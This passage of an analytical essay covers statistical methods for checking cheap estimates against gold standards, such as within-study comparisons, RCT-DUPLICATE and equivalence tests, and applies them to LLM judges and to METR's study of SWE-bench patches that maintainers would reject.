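In three more successes, the researchers chose a whole comparison group that already resembled the participants before any statistical adjustment. The writing-class researchers used students who had applied late or been hard to reach over the summer, and whose admission scores fell in the same narrow range. The two kinds of group gave effects of 0.57 and 0.59 on the English test. A study of welfare-to-work programs replaced each control group with people from another office in the same city. Over the next five years, the two groups' earnings didn't differ reliably in Oklahoma City, Detroit or Riverside, but they did in Portland, the smallest site. When the replacement group came from another state, the bias was obvious, and none of ten kinds of statistical analysis removed it.

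The last two successes started with groups that clearly differed, but the researchers knew how people had come to be in them. In one part of the Mexican research, the comparison group included villages too rich for the program, and 58% of the group's poor teenagers were in school, compared with 48% in the experiment's control group. Adjusting for the variables that officials had used to decide which families qualified brought the 58% down to 48%. Adjusting for standard survey facts, such as age, sex and household size, removed little of the gap. Similarly, if a company sends some of its model's outputs to experts and records exactly how it picked them, an analyst has a good chance of correcting for the choice.

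The mixed results came from a program for underweight babies and a lottery for permission to move from Tonga to New Zealand. In the baby study, the experiment found a gain of 6.4 points on a vocabulary test. All the nonrandomized estimates also showed a gain, but most were 2 to 5 points too high. Only one form of analysis came close, at 6.2. In the Tongan study, the worst estimate came from a regression that left out people's earlier earnings.

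One of the failures was a study of a dropout-prevention program, in which researchers planned 128 matched comparisons but found acceptably similar groups for only 29. The other was a study of class size in Tennessee, which matched pupils from 11 schools to pupils across the state without knowing how well any of them had done before. The experiment found that small classes raised scores by 12.7 percentile points, while the matched comparison found 17.8.

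Cook, Shadish and Wong argue that both failures involved weak studies and so don't count against good ones. They have a case, since a study of school achievement with no earlier test scores is plainly poor. But they judged the quality of these studies after the results were known, and a reviewer who can dismiss each failure as a bad example will never conclude that a method fails. AI evaluation researchers can avoid this by writing down what counts as an adequate judge or benchmark before they compare it with human labels.

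Some of the advice also applies less generally than it seemed to. In 2017 Wong, Valentine and Miller-Bain reviewed another twelve comparisons and concluded that insisting on local comparison groups can increase bias. This may happen when there are few good matches nearby, or when people choose to take part because of their motivation rather than where they live.

### Errors that cancel on average

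In 2003, Steven Glazerman, Dan Levy and David Myers pooled 12 within-study comparisons of job training. Individual nonrandomized estimates were often far from the experimental ones, but the averages of the two sets didn't differ reliably. Agreement on average is enough for someone who only wants the average effect of many programs and has reason to expect the errors to keep canceling. There is no theoretical reason why errors should cancel across studies, though, so they might not in the next dozen. An official deciding about one program has only one estimate, with no other errors to offset its own.

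RCT-DUPLICATE shows that database studies can differ widely from individual trials even when the average difference is small. Most of its results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event such as a heart attack occurs in two groups, and a ratio below 1 favors the drug being tested. On a logarithmic scale, the average difference between trial and database results was 0.01, but the range expected to contain 95% of the differences ran from −0.38 to 0.39. A single database study could give a ratio about a third lower than the trial's or nearly half higher. Some of this spread is random error in the trials and the database studies, not bias. Still, many of the drugs changed the risk by only 15% or 20%, so errors of this size could easily hide or reverse the effect.

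In a larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 106 pairs, each a randomized trial and a nonrandomized imitation of it. They found systematic errors within particular fields of medicine that nearly cancelled out overall. The imitations' ratios were 3% lower than the trials' overall, which is compatible with no average error, but they were 24% lower for blood clots in the veins and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes. A doctor who relied on the overall figure when reading a study of an asthma drug would be misled. Similarly, an LLM judge with no average error across ten models may score some of them too high and others too low.

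### Randomizing who gets to choose

Before 2008, nearly all within-study comparisons used what Keller (2019), in *Preliminary Results from a Six-Arm within-Study Comparison*, calls a "three-arm" design. Like LaLonde, researchers took a finished experiment and replaced its control group with people from elsewhere, who usually differed from the controls in several ways.

Shadish, M. H. Clark and Peter Steiner avoided this by randomly assigning 445 psychology students either to an experiment (235 students) or to a group that could choose their own course (210 students). In the experiment, chance decided whether a student took a short course in mathematics or in vocabulary. In the other group, 79 students chose mathematics and 131 chose vocabulary. Everyone took the same tests in the same place at the same time, and each course served as the control for the other. Because students were assigned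 to the two groups at random, the only systematic difference between the groups was whether students chose their course.

Students who chose mathematics were already better at it. In the experiment, the course raised mathematics scores by 4.01 points, while the raw comparison among students who chose their own course gave 5.01. Adjusting for all the recorded characteristics by ordinary regression brought this to 3.85, which removed 84% of the bias. For vocabulary, the adjustment removed 94%. More elaborate methods based on propensity scores did no better overall. The results depended on which characteristics were used, and the most important one for mathematics was how much students wanted to do the subject or avoid it. When the researchers matched students only on convenient facts such as demographics, they removed 17% of the bias in mathematics, and one version of the matching made the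 bias slightly worse.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 2.3 for the original bias of 1.00 point, and about −1.3 to 0.9 for the difference of −0.16 that remained after the regression adjustment. The students' earlier test scores show that the choosers differed, so the bias was probably real, but 445 students were too few to establish that the adjustment had removed it.

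Keller, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *A new four-arm within-study comparison*, describe a larger version with 2,200 participants. They based that number on how many people they would need to compare the two methods, which requires a larger sample than detecting the effect of a course does. They registered their analysis plan in advance and released the data. They also asked participants which course they would prefer before assigning them at random regardless of the answer, so the experiment can estimate the effect separately for people who wanted mathematics and people who didn't. The benchmark should cover the same people as the method being tested, and many nonrandomized methods estimate the effect only for those who chose the treatment.

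A company could use this design to test whether its usage logs accurately measure the effect of an AI tool. It would randomly divide its programmers into two halves. In one half, it would assign the tool at random, and in the other, programmers would choose whether to use it. If the logs from the second half showed the same effect as the experiment in the first, the company would have some basis for using logs when it can't run an experiment.

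### Why matching significance is a poor test

Many researchers have judged two results to agree if both are statistically significant or both are not. This rule fails even when nothing is wrong with either experiment. Suppose a real effect exists and each experiment has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting it. Both will detect it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both will miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they will match only 68% of the time. At 50% power, they will match half the time.

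The rule also counts some results as agreeing when they clearly disagree. In the Tennessee study, both estimates were significantly above zero, so they matched on significance, but they also differed significantly from each other. A school board weighing the cost of smaller classes would care whether the gain was 12.7 points or 17.8.

It makes more sense to examine the difference between the two estimates directly. If their standard errors are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of the difference is

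*s* = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two estimates' random errors. For separate samples *ρ* is zero. A *difference test* divides the difference by *s* and declares that the estimates disagree if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose an LLM judge rates 30% of a model's replies as unsafe, with a standard error of 3 points. Experts label a separate sample and rate 22% as unsafe, with a standard error of 4 points. The difference is 8 points and its standard error is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the judge matches the experts, because the same data are compatible with a judge that overstates the rate of unsafe replies by 18 points.

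Allan and Cribbie describe this as a logical error, because failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one. It also gives the developer a reason to run a worse study, since having experts label fewer replies widens the interval and makes the judge more likely to pass.

### Tests for equivalence

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of agreement. No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, as the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains. The researcher therefore chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be small enough to ignore, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the researcher makes one test against a difference above the margin and another against a difference below minus the margin. Both must succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval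 for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. (Each test has a 5% error rate and looks at only one end of the interval, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.)

Suppose the developer in the example can tolerate an error of 5 points. The 90% interval runs from about 0 to 16, which extends well past that margin, so the data don't show equivalence either, and the question remains open.

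In *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, Steiner and Wong (2018) recommend running both tests and reporting the combined result, which has four possible outcomes.

| | Equivalence test succeeds | Equivalence test fails |
|---|---|---|
| **No significant difference** | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
| **Significant difference** | Different, but by a trivial amount | Different |

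The indeterminate result is common in practice. Researchers tried eight versions of matching and regression on a school voucher program in Washington, D.C., where a lottery had provided an experimental benchmark. When the comparison group came from all the city's public schools, no estimate differed significantly from the benchmark, but none was equivalent to it either, even with a generous margin of 0.2 standard deviations. The samples were too small to tell whether the methods worked, yet the researchers could have reported that all of them did if they had run only a difference test, or that none did if they had run only an equivalence test. When they limited the comparison group to children whose families had applied for vouchers, between 38% and 63% of the estimates were equivalent at that margin, depending on the method.

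AI researchers have a big advantage because they can have the judge and the experts label the same replies. *Designs of Empirical Evaluations of Nonexperimental Methods in Field Settings* (Wong and Steiner, 2018) distinguishes comparisons with independent arms from those with dependent arms, and labeling the same replies makes the arms dependent. If the sample happens to contain unusually many unsafe replies, both estimates rise and the difference between them hardly changes.

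If the estimates in the example came from the same replies, with the same standard errors and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall to √(25 − 19.2), or about 2.4 points, and the 95% interval would shrink to about 3 to 13. The difference would then be significant, with the judge overstating the danger, and the equivalence test would still fail.

A correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates is realistic. In the *SARSteer* comparison, where people and the judge labeled the same 500 responses and disagreed on 46, the implied correlation is 0.82. The judge's signed error of 8 points has a 95% interval of about 5 to 11 points, whereas two separate samples of 500 would have given about 2 to 14.

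Having the experts and the judge label the same responses also reduces the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a judge has no signed error but disagrees with experts as often as the *SARSteer* judge did. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, a developer would need about 315 responses labeled by both the experts and the judge. With separate samples, the experts and the judge would each have to label about 1,650. For a margin of 2 points, the shared sample would need nearly 2,000 responses. Steiner, Sheehan and Wong provide formulas for planning replication studies in this way in *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*.

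Equivalence in this sense concerns only the signed error, in which false positives and false negatives cancel out. A developer who cares about individual verdicts has to set a separate limit on the rate of each.

### Choosing the margin

Whether two results agree depends on how large a difference is allowed, and that margin can't be derived from statistics. Glazerman, Levy and Myers suggested that two estimates of a training program's effect on annual earnings agree if they are within $1,000 of each other, but other researchers didn't adopt this margin. In the Kentucky study, the experimental effect was about $1,350, so an estimate of $350 would have counted as agreement, even though the program might be worth its cost if it raised earnings by $1,350 but not if it raised them by $350.

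It is better to base the margin on the decision the results will inform. If a regulator allows up to 10% unsafe replies and a judge estimates a model's rate at 3%, an error of 5 points wouldn't change whether the model passes, but if the estimate is 9%, an error of 2 points could. A developer who validates a judge once and uses it for many models should therefore choose a margin small enough for the closest decision the developer expects to face.

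Errors in one direction may also matter more than errors in the other. A regulator who worries only about missed danger can use a one-sided test, which checks whether the data rule out understating the unsafe rate by more than the margin. The *SARSteer* judge overstates the overall unsafe rate, so it would easily pass this test but fail a two-sided test with a 5-point margin.

Researchers should choose the margin and the test before seeing the data, because the same results can agree under one rule and disagree under another. Steiner, Sheehan and Wong showed that, in a well-known set of repeated psychology experiments, the number judged to have replicated depended on the measure used.

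### How RCT-DUPLICATE scored agreement

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School ran RCT-DUPLICATE with funding from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted to know when it could rely on nonrandomized data. They chose trials that seemed possible to reproduce with insurance records. For each one, they wrote a protocol imitating the trial's patients, treatments and outcomes, and registered it publicly before analyzing how the drug affected the outcome. They then used more than 100 characteristics to match patients who started the drug with similar patients who started another one.

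The team fixed three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance:

- *Significance agreement* requires both estimates and their confidence intervals to fall on the same side of "no effect". Partial agreement counts if the trial set out to show only that a drug was no worse than another and the database study met that standard.
- *Estimate agreement* requires the database estimate to fall inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
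- *Standardized difference agreement* is the difference test for separate samples, with a limit of 1.96.

The measures often disagree. These are six of the pairs, with hazard ratios and 95% intervals.

| Trial and condition | Trial | Database | Significance | Estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER, diabetes | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DECLARE-TIMI 58, diabetes | 0.83 (0.73–0.95) | 0.69 (0.59–0.81) | Yes | No | Yes |
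| PLATO, heart disease | 0.84 (0.77–0.92) | 0.92 (0.83–1.02) | No | Yes | Yes |
| DAPA-CKD, kidney disease | 0.61 (0.51–0.72) | 0.80 (0.52–1.26) | No | No | Yes |
| PRONOUNCE, prostate cancer | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | 1.35 (0.94–1.93) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PARADIGM-HF, heart failure | 0.80 (0.73–0.87) | 1.02 (0.91–1.14) | No | No | No |

PRONOUNCE passes all three tests mainly because the trial was imprecise. Its result was compatible with anything from a 41% reduction in risk to almost a tripling, so most database results would have agreed with it. DAPA-CKD passes the difference test for a similar reason, but there the database study was imprecise, not the trial. None of the three tests is an equivalence test, so none can show that two results are close.

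Over all 32 trials, 75% of the pairs met the significance measure (56% fully and 19% partly), 66% met the estimate measure and 75% met the difference measure. These figures shouldn't be compared with 100%, because even two unbiased studies of the same question would meet the difference measure only 95% of the time. If they were equally precise, they would meet the estimate measure only about 83% of the time, because both estimates vary by chance and the trial's interval accounts for the variation in only one. The database studies fell short of these rates too, but by less than they fell short of 100%.

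The project also reported a correlation of 0.82 between the trial and database results, but leaving out one or two unusual trials gave values from 0.44 to 0.86. Correlation also doesn't reflect constant errors, so it would have been no lower if every database estimate had been too high by the same amount.

### Different questions or wrong answers

Agreement was much better when the database study could copy the trial's design closely. The team divided the pairs into two groups of 16 by how many features of the trial they could not reproduce.

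| | Closely copied | Less closely copied |
|---|---|---|
| Significance agreement, full or partial | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 88% | 50% |
| Difference agreement | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The IMPACT trial tested a combined inhaler for chronic lung disease and found that it reduced flare-ups, with a ratio of 0.85. The database study found a significant effect in the opposite direction, with a ratio of 1.13. But patients who joined the trial had to stop their previous treatment, which can itself bring on flare-ups. The trial therefore measured the drug's effect partly among people who had just lost a treatment that worked, and the insurance records contained no comparable group. The two studies had different estimands, so their disagreement isn't good evidence that the records gave a biased answer.

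The team devised this grouping after the results were in. Wang and Schneeweiss call it exploratory and say that the effects of design differences, bias and chance are hard to separate. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues also found a higher correlation among closely copied trials (0.83) than among all 106 pairs (0.58). But that review isn't fully independent, because it includes the RCT-DUPLICATE trials and uses that project's definition of a close copy.

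When a trial and a database study disagree, the trial's estimate may sometimes be the inaccurate one. EINSTEIN-DVT and EINSTEIN-PE tested the same blood thinner with almost identical designs, in patients with clots in the legs and in the lungs, respectively. For EINSTEIN-DVT, the trial ratio was 0.68 and the database ratio was 0.75. For EINSTEIN-PE, they were 1.12 and 0.67. The EINSTEIN-PE pair fails on both estimate and difference agreement, but the trial's interval ran from 0.75 to 1.68, so chance may explain much of the gap.

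The strictest form of blinding is to make the cheap estimate before the gold-standard result exists. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this for seven trials that were still running. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) gives the results for the six with data so far. Four of the predictions fell inside the trial's confidence interval, and the same four passed the difference test. One of the misses was a diabetes trial that the team had already classed as hard to copy. The other, on blood thinners for patients with clots, was supposed to be a close copy, but the database study gave a ratio of 0.67 and the trial gave 0.44.

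AI developers could easily make such predictions. Before an expert panel or a human red team starts work, a developer can record what its automated grader found and what expert result would count as agreement. This prevents the developer from adjusting the grader, the margin or the definition of a fair comparison once the experts have reported.

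## Automated code graders against project maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model gets the written report of a problem, called an *issue*, and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and an automated grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The patch has to pass all of these tests, which check that it fixes the problem and hasn't broken anything else.

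In a real project, a patch also has to satisfy a *maintainer*, someone who decides which changes to merge into the official code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) On average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, but the maintainers would have merged their patches for only about 23%.

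### Why a coding score matters for safety

AI developers use coding scores to help judge how much a model could do on its own, including how much it could speed up AI research. Anthropic wanted to know when its Claude models could complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It used 45 SWE-bench Verified problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour, and set the threshold at solving half of them, or 22.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an average of 20.4 problems solved. Anthropic later reported 21.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a single unfair test could have kept that model below the threshold.

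The result probably made little practical difference, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures it had linked to this threshold. Its models had also become too capable for most of its other autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic based its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. OpenAI, however, still uses coding benchmark results to inform its deployment and safety decisions, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

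Automated tests can make a model look more capable than it is by passing bad patches, or less capable by failing good ones. The second error is more dangerous if a company treats a low score as evidence of safety.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

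The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has a recognizable style and the human patches were already part of the projects.

METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, because the projects' usual automatic checks weren't available. This breaks the rule that human labelers shouldn't know the proxy's result, and it may have made the maintainers more lenient. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which it describes as generous to the AI patches, so the gap between the grader and the maintainers might be larger in ordinary review.

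Each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, so earlier reviews could have influenced later ones. METR found no sign of this, but its estimate was imprecise. Acceptance rose by 1.6 points per round of reviews, with a standard error of 3.7, so an increase of almost 9 points per round is also consistent with the data.

### Dividing by the human baseline

To find out how reliable the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejected AI patch isn't necessarily a bad one.

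Developers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five independent verdicts on each. All five verdicts agreed for only 62% of the patches.

METR's solution is to divide the maintainers' acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The published gaps imply these averages for the five models:

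- Without the adjustment, the gap is 57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9 points.
- The adjusted acceptance rate is 22.7 ÷ 0.68 = 33.4%.
- With the adjustment, the gap is 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2 points.

The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests, as expected when the tests come from the same pull requests as the patches. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. By these averages, the share they would not merge is 61% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

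The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, which leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Including this uncertainty would raise the standard error to about 4.3 points and widen the 95% interval from about 19–30 points to about 16–33, still clearly above zero.

Whether dividing is right depends on why the maintainers rejected the human patches. Suppose that a share *q* of the AI patches that pass the tests deserve to be merged. Maintainers accept a deserving patch with probability *a* and an undeserving one with probability *b*. Then

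share accepted = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If *b* is zero, *q* is the share accepted divided by *a*. METR uses this formula with *a* = 68%. It gives the right answer if all the human patches should have been merged, maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and they never accept a bad patch.

The last condition is unlikely to hold exactly. The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests. If they accept 10% of undeserving patches, *q* is 51% instead of 58%, and the adjusted gap grows from 24 points to about 28.

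The condition about human patches matters more. A project's standards may have risen since it merged a patch, or the original reviewer may have been careless. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, found that only 59% of the human-written fixes in one comparison had received a review or comment from a third party. If all the rejected human patches fell short of today's standards, the maintainers made no mistakes, and the true gap is the unadjusted 34.9 points. Dividing by 68% would then understate the gap by excusing AI patches for defects that human patches share.

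The adjusted figure would still be useful for comparing AI patches with human ones. But anyone who wants to know how many AI patches a project would merge without changes needs the unadjusted figure.

There is some evidence that many of the rejections were matters of taste. Maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%, with around 85% of them scoring at least 80%. But a slightly stricter standard could also produce near misses. METR divided the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers. If both had reviewed every patch, their disagreements would have shown how much depends on the reviewer.

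Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new test against an imperfect one. The correction methods in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* require that the imperfect test's error rates are known and that its errors are independent of the new test's. METR has only a rough estimate of how often maintainers reject good patches and no estimate of how often they accept bad ones, so it makes sense that METR reports both gaps.

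### Correct code and acceptable code

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5's patches had substantially worse code quality than the Claude models' patches.

An example from another benchmark shows how strict maintainers can be about working code. One task in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same either way, but under the grading rules this is a reason to refuse the patch, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

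Such a flaw matters more to a project that will maintain the code for years than to someone asking whether a model could automate AI research or break into a computer, where the code mainly has to work. Correctness is probably the better gold standard for those purposes, and the tests come closer to it than METR's gap suggests.

Several studies have looked only at whether patches are correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared the behavior of passing patches with that of the official fixes. It estimated that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by 6.4 points on average. In *SecProbe* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repair security flaws, an expert looked for incomplete repairs among 100 patches that had passed the tests and found 8.

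In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a larger figure by writing harder tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model invent patches that were wrong but still passed, then added tests to catch them. One original test, for example, checked only passwords stored as text, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 20% failed the new ones. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving from first place to fifth.

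The harder tests also misgrade some patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 60 patches that had failed the harder tests and judged eight to be correct. In seven of those cases, the test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. The paper also found that three of 30 patches that had passed were wrong.

Incorrect patches therefore seem to inflate scores by roughly 6 to 15 points. The studies cover different models and projects, so subtracting these figures from METR's gap wouldn't be valid. But the studies suggest that much of the gap comes from working code that maintainers would reject.

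### Patches that failed the tests

The maintainers reviewed every usable AI patch that passed the tests, but only 31 that failed. METR's main analysis assumes the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed. *Partial verification* means applying the gold standard only to cases selected using the proxy, and it can badly distort the proxy's apparent accuracy.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example from cancer screening. A scan flags 100 of 500 patients, and 75 of the 100 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients the scan doesn't flag, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the patients who had biopsies are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 flagged patients and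 50 among the other 400. The scan then catches only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

METR assumes that maintainers would merge none of the patches that fail the tests. This can only make the gap look bigger, because any failing patch they would have merged would raise their acceptance rate. To check the assumption, METR looked at the 31 failing patches that maintainers did review, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues (3.7%).

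METR calls this the grader's false-negative rate, but calculates it as a share of the issues with failing patches. The usual false-negative rate is the share of acceptable patches that the grader fails, which is between 6% and 7% if 3.7% of failing patches are acceptable.

Correcting for 3.7% would reduce the adjusted gap by about 2 points. But that rate comes from one case in 27, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and correcting for 19% would cut the gap to about 12 points. This range assumes a random sample, but the 31 patches were the ones that maintainers had reviewed in a pilot and a later check.

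OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too strict because they enforced details of the original fix. For instance, one set of tests uses a function called "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

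Both findings could be true. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, where unfair tests should be most common. It also asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, whereas METR asked whether particular failing patches were acceptable, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

Still, the audit makes METR's assumption look riskier, especially for better models. As models improve, they fail fewer problems through their own mistakes, so unfair tests account for a larger share of their failures. The flawed problems that OpenAI found make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the models for METR's study, mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

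Newer models seem to pass many of these unfair tests anyway. According to Vals AI, which runs AI benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 solves about 97% of the 500 problems, so it must pass most of those that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Memorization is one likely reason. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for some problems, and a model that can reproduce the fix may also produce the function name that the tests require.

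OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that unfinished patches could pass.

### Level, ranking and trend

METR's results provide much stronger evidence about the level of the scores than about how fast models are improving. The table shows the gap between the tests and the maintainers, and how much it grew per year, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets. All rows except the second use the human baseline.

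| Sample | Gap | Yearly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large in every sample, but more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn. METR recruited only one pytest maintainer, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or that person is stricter. The standard errors don't cover this uncertainty, because they account for chance in the patches but not in the selection of maintainers.

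Whether the gap is growing is far less certain. The main estimate, 9.6 points a year, isn't significant at the usual 5% level. It falls to 4.1 when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5. For scikit-learn, the trend reverses. METR treats the overall trend as weak evidence that models improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard.

The gap may also have grown partly because test scores rose. The published figures imply that scores rose by about 28 points a year. If the maintainers had always accepted the same proportion of passing patches, the adjusted gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did. A widening gap in points therefore doesn't show that passing patches were getting worse.

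*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, went further. It argued that a flat line fits the maintainers' acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Data from five models and four maintainers can't support such a strong conclusion.

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated about 50 minutes using the tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5 ranked second by the tests, at 39 minutes, but by the maintainers' decisions its horizon was only 2 minutes, the same as the oldest model's. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary enough in length, but they do suggest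 that the tests can misrank models that differ in code quality.

### Newer models and later work

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt at a patch and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. METR suggests that a future study compare how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished patch. It also says the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed developers down in its earlier randomized trial.

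The models are now old, and METR used them with only one set of supporting software. Epoch AI upgraded that software in February 2026, after the runs that METR used, and scores rose significantly. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, contained no follow-up with newer models.

Other researchers have tried to build the maintainers' standards into the grader. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned maintainers' review comments into automated tests and found that many working patches still broke the maintainers' requirements. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, has 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and decided what would make a patch unacceptable. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

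These scores don't replicate METR's result, because the tasks are different and software judged the patches instead of maintainers. The software applies rules the maintainers wrote, partly through tests and partly through a language model that reads the code. Lu and colleagues report that this grader has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, but it is still a proxy for the maintainers' own judgment. The maintainers could check it by reviewing a random sample of patches, including some that failed, without knowing the grader's verdicts.

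## Why an accurate grader can still distort a comparison

Many safety studies report a difference between two conditions. For example, a developer might want to know whether new training reduced unsafe replies, or whether a model makes up more facts when a user insists. Researchers usually justify the grader by citing its accuracy across all outputs from both conditions. That accuracy can be high while the reported difference is badly wrong, because the grader may make different mistakes in each condition.

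### How errors enter a difference

Let *p* be the true share of unsafe replies, *α* a grader's false-positive rate and *β* its false-negative rate. The grader's signed error is then

*b* = *α*(1 − *p*) − *βp*,

and the share of replies it flags is *q* = *p* + *b*.

With two conditions, the true contrast is *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the grader reports *q*₁ − *q*₂. The error in the contrast is therefore

(*q*₁ − *q*₂) − (*p*₁ − *p*₂) = *b*₁ − *b*₂.

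A grader that overstates the unsafe rate by 20 points in both conditions still gives the correct difference between them, while a grader that is 3 points too high in the first condition and 3 points too low in the second gives a difference that is off by 6 points.

Epidemiologists worked out decades ago how mistakes in classifying patients can distort a comparison between groups. In 1954, Irwin Bross examined how these errors affect the conclusions of significance tests, and in 1977 Copeland and co-authors studied how they bias estimates of relative risk. Epidemiologists call the errors *non-differential* if the error rates are the same in both groups and *differential* if they aren't. *Information bias*, a chapter on research methods from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives an example of differential error. Women who work night shifts may go to breast cancer screening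 less often, so doctors may miss more of their cancers. A study comparing them with other women could then understate the risk of night work.

### Equal error rates shrink the difference

Suppose a grader has *α* = 0.10 and *β* = 0.20 in both conditions, and the true unsafe rates are 50% and 10%.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
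| Unsafe replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 40% | 8% | |
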